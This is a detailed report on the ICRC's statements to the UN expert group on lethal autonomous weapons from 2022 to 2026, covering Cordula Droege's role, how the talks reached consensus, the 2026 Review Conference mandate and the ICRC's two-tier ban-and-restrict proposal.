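# Cordula Droege and the ICRC's statements to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons

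## The expert group, the ICRC's part in it, and which words are Droege's

Cordula Droege is an international lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict. She was formerly its chief legal officer and is now its Director of International Law, Movement and Partnerships. In Geneva, the ICRC regularly addresses the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems ("the Group"), where states discuss how to regulate weapons that select and strike targets on their own. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. It publishes its statements to the Group under its own name, and no known source credits Droege by name with an intervention there.

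### The Convention and its expert group

The Group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention mainly sets out scope, membership and procedure, while the protocols attached to it contain the bans and restrictions. A state that joins (a "High Contracting Party") must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties can add protocols as weapons change, as they did in 1995 with a ban on blinding lasers, or tighten old ones, as they did in 1996 with the protocol on landmines.

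Autonomous weapons came onto the agenda in 2013, when the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such meetings began in 2014. At the end of 2016 a Review Conference, the CCW's main decision-making meeting, held about every five years, replaced them with the Group. The Group is open to all the parties and first met in 2017. In its statement to that first session, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the ICRC welcomed the move to "more formal discussions" and expected states to start building on common ground, such as the broad agreement that humans must keep control over the use of force.

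The Group decides by consensus, without a vote. A text passes if no High Contracting Party objects, so one delegation can stop a text that all the others support. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a transcript of the committee that prepared the latest Review Conference, shows the procedure. The chair asks whether he may assume that the meeting agrees, sees no objection, and declares the matter decided.

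When the Group opened its last session under the current mandate, on 31 August 2026, the Russian delegate agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that the confirmation would become null and void if any non-governmental participant "politicised" the work or accused a state. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took note and moved on. He had the room for 30 more hours, too little time to lose a day to procedure.

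### A mandate that leaves the legal force open

At their 2023 annual meeting, the High Contracting Parties set the Group's task for 2024 to 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Group had to agree on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as well as any further measures.

That phrase is a compromise. An "instrument" may be a treaty or a protocol, which creates legal obligations, but diplomats also use the word for a political declaration, which does not. "Elements" are components of such a document rather than a complete draft. The rest of the mandate also leaves the legal status open, because the Group must take into account both the CCW's existing protocols, which are law, and "other options", which need not be. A government opposed to a treaty could therefore help draft rules without conceding that they would bind it, while a government in favour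 could treat the same text as a first draft of the treaty. Sierra Leone took the second view in March 2025, when its delegate called the text a starting point for negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

Under this arrangement, even full success would produce no law. Another body, in practice a Review Conference, would have to decide to negotiate. In den Bosch described the task to delegates in August 2026 as "Nothing less, but also nothing more."

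The Group met for ten days a year and worked from a "rolling text", an evolving draft of the elements written by its chair, Robert in den Bosch. Between sessions he revised the draft and consulted informally. He circulated a new version on 5 June 2026, put it into a draft final report on 7 July and made further suggestions on 11 August. The report was due at the Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026.

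### What the ICRC can do in the room

The ICRC is not a state, so it cannot be a High Contracting Party and attends as an observer. The mandate requires consensus among the parties, so the ICRC has no vote and cannot block a text it thinks is too weak.

As an observer, the ICRC can speak at some length and submit papers. On 3 March 2025 the chair called on its delegate between South Africa and Italy, in the middle of the list of states. At the 2026 preparatory committee, states spoke first and observers afterwards. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), filed in August, welcomed the Group's draft report and praised the chair and the parties for the set of elements in it. Informal consultations separate observers from parties more strictly. In June 2026 the chair met the parties on the 19th and 22nd and the observers on the 24th.

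The ICRC has no vote and can only argue against a state's objection, but it partly makes up for this by supplying words that states then adopt. In the dispute over "lethal", it would rather delete the word from the text, because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought, protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects objects too. Knowing that some states would not give the word up, it drafted a fallback paragraph under which "lethal" would also cover injury to people and damage to objects. The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), the transcript of that March afternoon, records the response. Brazil had already read the proposal out in the morning. Sierra Leone, Colombia and Peru supported it, and Germany was looking into it. Israel wanted to keep the word but was wary of defining it, arguing that states disagreed so much about its meaning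 that the attempt could take the Group further from consensus.

Eighteen months later the same thing happened on a smaller scale. In a discussion of how armies should test these weapons, Mexico thanked the ICRC for its remarks and accepted the addition of the term "representativeness", according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC uses "autonomous weapon system" to mean a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

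Before the attack, people usually decide what kind of thing the weapon may strike and give the system a generalised description of it, called the target profile. For a weapon used against tanks, this might be a certain shape and heat signature. After a person activates or launches the weapon, the system compares data from its sensors with the profile. The weapon strikes when an object or person matches, though nobody has chosen that particular target. The user may not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the Group whose printed year is wrong, treats this as the underlying problem. The landmine is an old example, and the crudest. It also strikes whatever sets it off, and the ICRC pointed out that states had already accepted legal limits on mines for that reason.

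The definition excludes many weapons. A missile that homes in on a vehicle picked out by the soldier who fired it falls outside the definition because a human selected the target, however advanced the guidance.

The Group has argued about which steps a machine must perform before the weapon falls under the rules. The draft of early 2025 used "identify", "select" and "engage". On 3 March 2025, the ICRC's delegate explained that the organisation understands "identify" to mean determining a general target profile, or a list of potential targets, for input to the system, and "select" to mean matching a specific person or object against that profile or list. The ICRC asked the Group not to make "identify" a compulsory condition. Otherwise, a weapon might escape the rules merely because a human had written its target profile, even though the machine still chose whom or what to hit.

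Israel argued the opposite, that the definition should cover only machines that perform all three functions independently. It worried that a looser definition would include homing missiles that armies have used for decades and that "raise no real issue of autonomy". This is a fair objection to a definition based on identifying and engaging alone. It applies much less to the ICRC's version, which requires both selecting and engaging and so already excludes a missile fired at a vehicle that a person has chosen. The disagreement is narrower than the exchange made it sound, and concerns weapons for which people write the target profile and the machine does everything after that.

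The ICRC's delegate added that a broad definition is not a broad ban, since only some of the weapons it covers would be prohibited.

### Droege's office

Droege joined the ICRC in 2005. Before that she worked on human rights and international law for the Max Planck Institute for International Law, the International Commission of Jurists and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. She headed the legal advisers to the ICRC's operations and was chief of staff to its president before she took over the legal division. The date of that appointment is unclear. *Cordula Droege*, an undated profile by Atlas Women, a network of women in international law, gives her title as chief legal officer and head of the legal division, and her previous post as chief of staff.

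That title is now out of date. The ICRC's *Cordula Droege*, her page on the organisation's law and policy blog, lists chief legal officer among her former posts. The organisation chart that the ICRC (2026) issued in June shows her present directorship next to the directorship of operations. The ICRC's vacancy notice *Head of the Legal Division* had a closing date of 22 March 2026, which suggests that she moved up around then.

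Both of Droege's jobs cover autonomous weapons. *Cordula Droege*, an author's note on the law and policy site Just Security, lists advocacy for humanitarian disarmament among the chief legal officer's duties. As director, she leads the ICRC's work on humanitarian disarmament and IHL. She probably approved the ICRC's positions on a new weapons treaty before they were presented in Geneva, but this is an inference from her place in the organisation. Her official biography does not cover who drafts or clears the ICRC's statements.

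The stages between a finished text and the public record are easier to follow. The UN asks delegations to send in their statements in advance so that the interpreters can prepare, but delegates often have to adapt them when they speak. The intervention of 3 March 2025 answered points that Pakistan, Switzerland, Finland and others had made that same morning, so at least part of it must have been written that day. Afterwards, the UN posts a statement on the meeting's page only if the delegation submits it. The published text may therefore differ from the spoken one, and sometimes the ICRC says so. *Preserving humanity in times of conflict demands strict abidance by constraints* (2023), which the ICRC wrote for the annual meeting of the CCW's parties and not for the Group, notes in its heading that a delegate gave a shorter version orally.

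### Who spoke

The ICRC's statements to the Group in March 2023 and March 2024, *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023) and *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), are headed as statements by the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the headings don't name a speaker. *Autonomous weapons* (2023), which the ICRC issued after the May 2023 session, is headed the same way.

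This looks like a habit rather than an oversight, because the ICRC does name its presidents. It credited its address to the December 2021 Review Conference to Peter Maurer, then its president. In the published text, he speaks in the first person and calls on states to "rise to the occasion". The ICRC also named his successor as the speaker of *Preserving human control over the use of force* (Spoljaric, 2025), an address to UN consultations outside the CCW. Neither of these was a session of the Group. The Review Conference of November 2026 was not a session of the Group either, and during it the ICRC published *Autonomous weapons* (2026), with only the institution named in the title.

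UN transcripts are little help in identifying who spoke for the ICRC. Speech-recognition software produces them, and the UN warns that they are not official records. In the transcript for 3 March 2025, the chair gives the floor to "the ICSC", and the long intervention that follows is labelled only "ICRC". The chair thanked the delegate for "her comments", so the speaker was a woman, but the ICRC sends more than one woman to Geneva. In the data behind the transcript of 2 September 2026, the speaker-name field is empty even for the chair.

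Speaker lists have the same defect. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a compilation by a disarmament group that follows these meetings, identifies speakers by delegation and "Mr." or "Ms.". For 3 August 2021, it lists both a "Mr." and a "Ms." for the ICRC under a single agenda item, so at least two people spoke for the ICRC that day. An entry reading "ICRC (Ms.)" is therefore not evidence that the speaker was Droege.

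Official attendance lists, such as UNODA's *List of participants* for 2019, give names and posts. Such a list could show that Droege sat in the ICRC's delegation at a given session, but not who read out which statement.

The heading of the statement with the wrong year assigns it to a meeting of the Group on "7–11 March 2021", but the Group's first session of 2021 opened in August. The text points to 2022. It says that 154 years have passed since the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an early agreement to limit weapons, and it looks back on eight years of CCW discussions, which began in 2014. It also says that the ICRC had urged states "at the end of last year" to agree on an ambitious mandate, which fits the Review Conference of December 2021. The right date is therefore 7–11 March 2022. It is less certain that a delegate read the statement out. The heading says only "prepared for the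 meeting", and the closing lines, which look forward to discussions "during the rest of this week", show only that the ICRC meant it for the opening.

Droege did publish one text on autonomous weapons under her own name, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (Droege, 2026). It appeared on the ICRC's blog on 15 October 2026, a month before the Review Conference, with a summary calling on states to establish rules on autonomous weapons. She wrote it for the blog's readers, six weeks after the Group's last session ended. Of the twelve posts on her contributor page, it is the only one the ICRC has filed under autonomous weapons.

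## How the statements judge the pace of agreement, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026 the ICRC came to think much better of the text the Group was considering. It remained impatient with the pace because states kept putting off the treaty negotiations it wanted. None of the judgements below carries Droege's name.

### Regret in 2022 and 2023

The ICRC's statement for the March 2022 session was confident in tone, although the mandate that states had just given the Group was unclear. The Group's final session of the year was over by the end of July. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, had brought draft conclusions in which the ICRC found much common ground. The draft recognised that people must exercise judgement and control over the use of force, that armies must never use some autonomous weapons, and that states must limit the rest. The ICRC wrote that the conclusions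 the Group then adopted "do not reflect the seriousness of the issue", and complained that they neither acknowledged the specific problems of these weapons nor gave any direction on how to address them. It was still confident that states would find a response, and called for steps to "pave the way towards treaty negotiations".

When the Group met again in March 2023, the ICRC repeated its regret, and most of the progress it welcomed had taken place outside the Group. Seventy states had made a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. The Netherlands and South Korea had hosted a summit on military AI in February. Less than two weeks before the session, more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states, some of them outside the CCW, had met in Costa Rica and called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. The list was an implicit criticism of the CCW delegates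 hearing it, since it showed that states could organise without them.

In May 2023, after what the ICRC called "nearly ten years" of discussions, the Group agreed on a set of non-binding prohibitions and limits. Later in the same statement the ICRC put the time at "over ten years", though the first informal meeting was in 2014, nine years earlier. The ICRC thought the structure could form the basis for new rules, and it welcomed the limits on types of target, duration, area and scale of use, but it found the wording on prohibitions too narrow to add anything to existing law.

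The ICRC also regretted that the Group had failed to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, which left the scope of its conclusions unsettled. It further regretted that the Group had dropped a requirement that these systems be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable, although Damico's draft contained the requirement and most delegations supported it. The ICRC had previously asked states to pave the way for negotiations, and now urged them to "formally launch negotiations".

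### A long mandate, 2024 and 2025

In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on political leaders to negotiate a treaty by 2026. The Group's new mandate also ran to 2026 but covered only the elements of an instrument. If the Group used all its time, treaty talks could hardly begin before the ICRC's deadline for finishing them.

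The ICRC addressed the pace of agreement in March 2024, when the Group's new mandate began. It was optimistic about the General Assembly, where 164 states had just supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, but it warned the Group that the long timeline "cannot foster complacency" (*Future generations must be protected from the serious risks*, 2024). Both the discussions and the weapons had advanced over the decade. Several companies claimed that their armed drones could strike autonomously, and some claimed that the drones had already done so in current wars. The ICRC found the claims of use extremely difficult to verify and asserted only that the infrastructure existed. Twenty months later, it had dropped this caution and wrote of the "increasing use" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

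The ICRC's opinion of the Group rose during 2025. In May Spoljaric told UN consultations outside the CCW that the Group had made "some progress", and by November the ICRC was welcoming "significant progress". On the last day of the Group's September session, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In a paper for the parties' annual meeting that November, the ICRC (2025) agreed with 39 High Contracting Parties that the text was ready to serve as that basis. These were probably the same 42 states minus three that had not joined the convention. The ICRC asked for negotiations to start "as soon as possible in 2026".

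It got no answer at the meeting, which lasted 31 minutes by Reaching Critical Will's count. Delegations had agreed to a shortened format, skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. The report set the dates of two more sessions of the Group, and the existing mandate continued.

### The report of September 2026

In 2026 the ICRC directed its appeals at the Review Conference in November. In June, its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* presented the conference as the chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Spoljaric and Guterres renewed their appeal in August. In the text the ICRC published, they wrote that "this year must mark a turning point" and asked states to move beyond "incremental discussions". They added that the conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding law (quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red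 Cross step up call for international rules*).

That month the ICRC also gave its most favourable assessment of the Group's work. In its working paper for the last session, it called the elements in the draft report a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It asked the Group to adopt all of them and strengthen them with several additions.

The Group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, after cutting the draft. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week as "monumental", according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report contains an agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.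 It recommends that the Review Conference consider and endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the Group might continue, but it does not recommend negotiations.

Brazil's delegate told the committee that the final version of the rolling text had dropped the references to the reliability, predictability and traceability of these weapons found in all earlier versions, and had weakened the language on prohibitions. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for proposing changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The ICRC's praise therefore applies to the August draft, not to the report that the Group adopted. Brazil and Cuba both regretted the cuts but still thought the remaining text was enough to start negotiating on.

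Since May 2023, the Group had closed one of the two gaps by arriving at a common description of the weapons, which the American delegate said "has long eluded us". It had made no progress on predictability and traceability. As in 2023, the chair's draft included a requirement of this kind that was deleted before adoption.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The recommendation left the next mandate entirely to the Review Conference. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair its committee on autonomous weapons, released a proposal on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, an article in a newsletter of the organisation Lex International, that states would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 and finish with a draft protocol. Seven countries from different regions had wanted a draft within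 a year, after 25 days of talks.

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. On Wednesday, 18 November, the ICRC published a statement, warning states in its title to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The title names only the ICRC, though the organization sometimes credits a member of staff. A month earlier, Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit in Droege's old division, had delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) to the disarmament committee.

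Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it changed in closed talks. By Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. It became a protocol, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

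The decision sets out two years of work to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but leaves open whether that instrument will be binding.

The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, would say only that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Løvold names Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. This is hearsay, and Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but it fits what Russia had said openly in September, when its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

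The American position was less blunt. According to the UN transcript, the US delegate asked in September for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and technical subgroups, to work out how existing law applies and when armies should review a modified weapon. The request avoided any promise of new law. The Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, in an extract reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), another AFP report, adds Israel to the states that opposed binding rules. Only Russia, though, is reported to have objected to the verb itself.

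How much the change of verb weakened the mandate is debatable. "Elaborate" was already in the Group's mandate for 2022, the year that ended in the conclusions the ICRC found so thin. But the Group's task has grown since then. In 2022 it had to elaborate "measures", from 2024 it had to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it has to produce the instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry read the decision as a mandate to begin drafting and called it a significant step forward. The move from "elements" to the instrument itself makes that a fair reading. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more serious, because those were the only words that specified what the Group should draft. Thöni still expected the process to separate the weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states can regulate, but supporters of that approach will have to win agreement on it again. A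 diplomat who attended told AFP that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

Spoljaric spoke to the UN Security Council on 24 November, three days after the conference ended. The speech's title (ICRC, 2026) states the general principle that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control, but contains no verdict on the new mandate. The ICRC had wanted a treaty by 2026, so by its own deadline the outcome is a failure. The parties have scheduled two more years of work on something that may not be a treaty.

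### What the counts of supporting states measure

The ICRC's main reason for optimism in its statements is the growing number of states in favour of new rules. Campaigners and journalists also cite such figures, though the figures are based on different acts by states. The best known is the headline figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*, which Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, published during the Review Conference.

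| When | States | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 70 | Joined a statement at the General Assembly | ICRC |
| February 2023 | 32 | Called, as a region, for urgent treaty negotiations | ICRC |
| 2023 | 164 | Supported a General Assembly resolution stressing the urgent need to act | ICRC |
| September 2025 | 42 | Declared themselves ready to negotiate in the CCW on the rolling text | Reaching Critical Will |
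| 29 October 2026 | 163 | Voted for a UN resolution on the subject | Løvold |
| November 2026 | 98 | Supported a legally binding instrument, by a campaign's tally | Stop Killer Robots |

The figures in the column count different kinds of support, so the drop from 164 to 42 and the later rise don't show that support collapsed and recovered. A state can vote for a resolution that stresses urgency without wanting a treaty. Signing up to negotiate on a particular draft in a particular forum is a much bigger commitment, so fewer states did it. The 98 lie somewhere between the two, since a state can support a treaty in principle and dislike the text on offer. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up just over three quarters of its 128 parties. The "around 100" and "nearly 100" in press reports may well come from the same tally.

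The two UN votes come closest to a like-for-like comparison. They were held three years apart, and their results differ by one vote. A large majority already supported some kind of action by 2023, so a lack of general support can't explain what happened afterwards.

### Consensus or substance

Because of the consensus rule, the Group adopted less than its chair had drafted in July 2022, May 2023 and September 2026. Schialer's mandate was also cut back in November 2026. Passages were lost despite majority support. Most delegations supported the requirement of predictability in 2023, and it would probably have stayed in under a majority vote.

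But results varied under the same consensus rule. In September 2026, Russia and the United States both joined the consensus on what these weapons are and on the need for control and human judgement. The language dropped that month and again in November was mostly language that could have become new obligations, so states do disagree about whether existing law is enough. Some technical questions are also unfinished. France, which was open to a negotiating mandate, listed several in September, including the testing of these weapons and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Those questions would take time under any voting rule. The consensus rule and the substance of the issues both slowed agreement, but the rule explains why a handful of states could hold up about a hundred.

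Defenders of the rule reply that this handful includes the states that matter most. Singapore's delegate made the case most fully at the September meeting. The delegate said that many would regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a premature one would fall short of it, and that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons could hardly be effective. India valued the CCW for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership. South Korea feared that different forums would develop rival sets of norms.

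This is a good argument for staying in the CCW but a weaker one for going slowly there. South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere and in the same speech demanded a clear negotiating mandate. A military power could also let a protocol pass without joining it, though it may still have reason to block one, because a protocol could discredit weapons it is building even if it never joined. India asked delegates to avoid "stigmatization" of the technology. Singapore's point depends on whether more talks make the military powers more likely to accept binding rules. Three years of talks did bring them to a shared description, but Russia's delegate told the same meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged".

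Austria's delegate did not believe that another round of deliberation would settle anything the Group had left open. Panama's delegate suggested that if the parties gave the Group much the same mandate again, they should cut its meetings to five days at most.

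## The two-tier approach and where the ICRC's version differs from the Group's

The ICRC's proposal has two tiers, the "prohibitions and restrictions" that dropped out of the new mandate in November 2026. The first tier bans some autonomous weapons, and the second limits how armies may design and use the rest. The Group's texts have a similar structure, but their first tier largely repeats what IHL already forbids, and they leave weapons that target people to the ordinary rules.

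The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) contains the fullest version of its two-tier approach in treaty language. The legal reasoning is in the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Neither document lists an author. No known source attributes a view on either tier to Droege. The closest is the summary of her October 2026 blog post, which calls for rules in general terms.

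### Judging a strike in advance

IHL places its duties on people. Before an attack, a commander must check that the target is military, that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers have taken all feasible precautions. A commander can make these judgements when ordering a missile strike on a particular bunker, but someone who switches on an autonomous weapon has to make them without knowing what it will hit.

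The ICRC concludes that the assessment must take place at activation and cover every strike that could follow, anywhere in the weapon's area and for as long as it is active. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but cites in support of its view the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. If the ICRC is right, a commander can use an autonomous weapon lawfully only when the range of possible outcomes, which both tiers are meant to keep narrow, is narrow enough to assess beforehand.

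### What the ICRC would ban

The first ban covers weapons that a human user cannot understand, predict and explain. Under the 2024 wording, the user must know how the weapon will function in its expected conditions, particularly what will trigger it, and must be able to predict and limit its effects as IHL requires. States could not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use a weapon that fails either test. IHL already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. The ICRC argues that using a weapon one cannot explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It is mainly concerned with machine-learning systems that can change their behaviour after an attack has begun, and with swarms that behave in ways nobody designed.

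The second ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any others with a target profile that represents people. The quoted phrase echoes the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's legal reason is that a person can gain protection within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly hurt to fight. A civilian who takes rifles from an army base is a lawful target if the rifles are for the enemy but not if the theft is for private profit, and a sensor cannot detect motive. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium read it as surrender.

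The ICRC also argues on ethical grounds that killing people through a machine process undermines both the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. In August 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

### What it would restrict

All other autonomous weapons would be allowed to strike only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. IHL also allows attacks on objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, like a hotel full of troops. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while they are aboard, but a target profile for the bus would match it at any time.

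The ICRC would also limit how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike, because increasing any of these makes circumstances more likely to change after the commander's assessment. In May 2023 and in the 2025 paper, it wanted armies to use these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, but the 2024 draft sets the looser standard of avoiding "concentrations" of civilians.

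Finally, a person should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off, since IHL requires attackers to call off an attack once they see that the target is not military. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a back-up that deactivates it.

Armies already observe many of these limits. According to an ICRC paper, they generally use autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can intervene. But the paper also describes a trend towards offensive loitering munitions and a broader range of targets, so this practice may not last.

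### The Group's formula of 2023

In May 2023, the Group agreed on a one-sentence prohibition, under which states must not use lethal autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with" international humanitarian law.

The ICRC objected that this sentence covers only the use of weapons, so a state could develop and stockpile a weapon that was unlawful by design without breaching it. The sentence also arguably misses weapons that are unlawful in some circumstances but not all. The ICRC's most serious objection was that the sentence doesn't specify which types of weapon it covers, and so "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". That criticism is hard to answer, because the sentence would be equally true of rifles.

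The limits the Group listed for other weapons came closer to the ICRC's second tier, but they lacked detail. For instance, the Group wanted states to limit the types of target but did not say which types to allow.

### From the draft to the adopted report

The May and December 2025 versions of the Group's rolling text restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened by stating that there was no consensus on any part of the text until there was consensus on all of it. The restriction had been removed by July 2026.

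Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, told the chair in January 2026 that the prohibitions in the rolling text largely repeated existing law. It wanted a ban on weapons that target people and another on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The ICRC has not proposed the second ban. It wrote in its 2024 submission that human control over a weapon's effects is the principle behind all the rules, and that a treaty need not state it as a separate requirement.

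In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC defended most of the chair's draft and asked for two additions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

| Element | The ICRC's request, August 2026 | The adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Keep, without narrowing it | Contains an agreed description |
| Prohibitions | Keep all four paragraphs | One paragraph removed; weaker language, according to Brazil |
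| Human judgement and control | Keep, with the detailed measures | Keeps the requirement and specifies how people exercise control |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Keep | Requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Add | Not among the elements the chair listed |
| Limit to military objectives by nature | Add | Not among the elements the chair listed |

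The two additions almost certainly failed, because Russia opposes any new prohibitions or restrictions and still joined the consensus on the report. On 3 December, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), whose subtitle refers to the urgent need to "revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The chair announced the removal of the prohibition paragraph on 3 September, the day before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already have. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. If so, part of the gap the ICRC criticised in 2023 has reopened.

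The ICRC would ban weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain. The Group kept only the requirement on understanding, as a measure to reduce risk rather than a ban. The requirement on predictability became weaker in stages. The chair first softened the text to ensure only that the weapon "can be understood", on the ground that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. When he presented the adopted report to the United Nations preparatory committee, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances can be understood.

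The ICRC did better on human control, although states interpreted the result differently. According to the UN transcript, one delegate at the last session wanted to keep the concept because investigators would otherwise struggle to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime. Hours before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control.

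The agreed description of the weapons covers weapons and technological components that, working together, are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with deadly effect without a human operator intervening. It is narrow in that it keeps both "identifying" and the link to death, which the ICRC had wanted to loosen, but the word "capable" makes it broad. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that a sensor or data-processing engine in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply one with targets. States might then have to review the legality of such a component as they would a weapon's, and Sari finds it unclear whether the Group intended this.

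### One munition under both versions

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where an army launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over a stretch of the front line and dives on the first thing that matches its target profile.

In the first case, the target profile is the signal of a type of military radar. The ICRC would allow the munition's use if the user knows what else could trigger it, the flight is short, the area is small and free of civilians, and an operator can call off the strike. If the strike is part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh its advantage in the context of the whole attack. The Group's text also allows this use, subject to IHL and to human judgement and control. The munition probably counts as "lethal" even though it targets radars, because radars have crews and the term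 depends on what a weapon can do.

The Group's description and the ICRC's definition may differ even here. Shortly before adoption, the chair distinguished a "specific group of targets" that planners choose themselves, such as one particular formation, from a category of targets within which the weapon chooses. According to the United Nations transcript, only the category clearly stays within the Group's description. If an army has already located a radar battery and the munition only chooses which of its radars to hit, the Group's elements may not apply. The ICRC's definition has no such exception, and the munition arguably still selects the target.

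Now suppose the army replaces the radar profile with that of a utility truck because enemy soldiers have taken over such trucks. The ICRC's second tier rules this out, since similar trucks may be carrying fleeing civilians. Under the Group's elements, the commander has to decide each time whether civilian trucks are likely to be in the area, and may go ahead if they are not.

If the munition had a human target profile, the ICRC would forbid the army to use it or even develop it, wherever the fighting was. The Group has no rule for this type of weapon. Under existing law, using it in a town full of civilians would be unlawful, but an army could argue that using it against an isolated infantry position was lawful.

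The last variant learns new targets during use. It first looks for radars but, after several flights, starts attacking generator trucks because they are often parked beside radars. The ICRC's first ban covers this weapon, since the user could not have known at launch what would trigger a strike. The Group's approach may well prohibit it too. The July draft prohibited using these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires, and Türkiye was still citing that paragraph as a statement of existing obligations hours before adoption. But the Group would have each army apply the test to its own weapon, and an army could claim that trials had shown how far the munition's learning would go, whereas the ICRC wants to stop such a weapon at the design stage.

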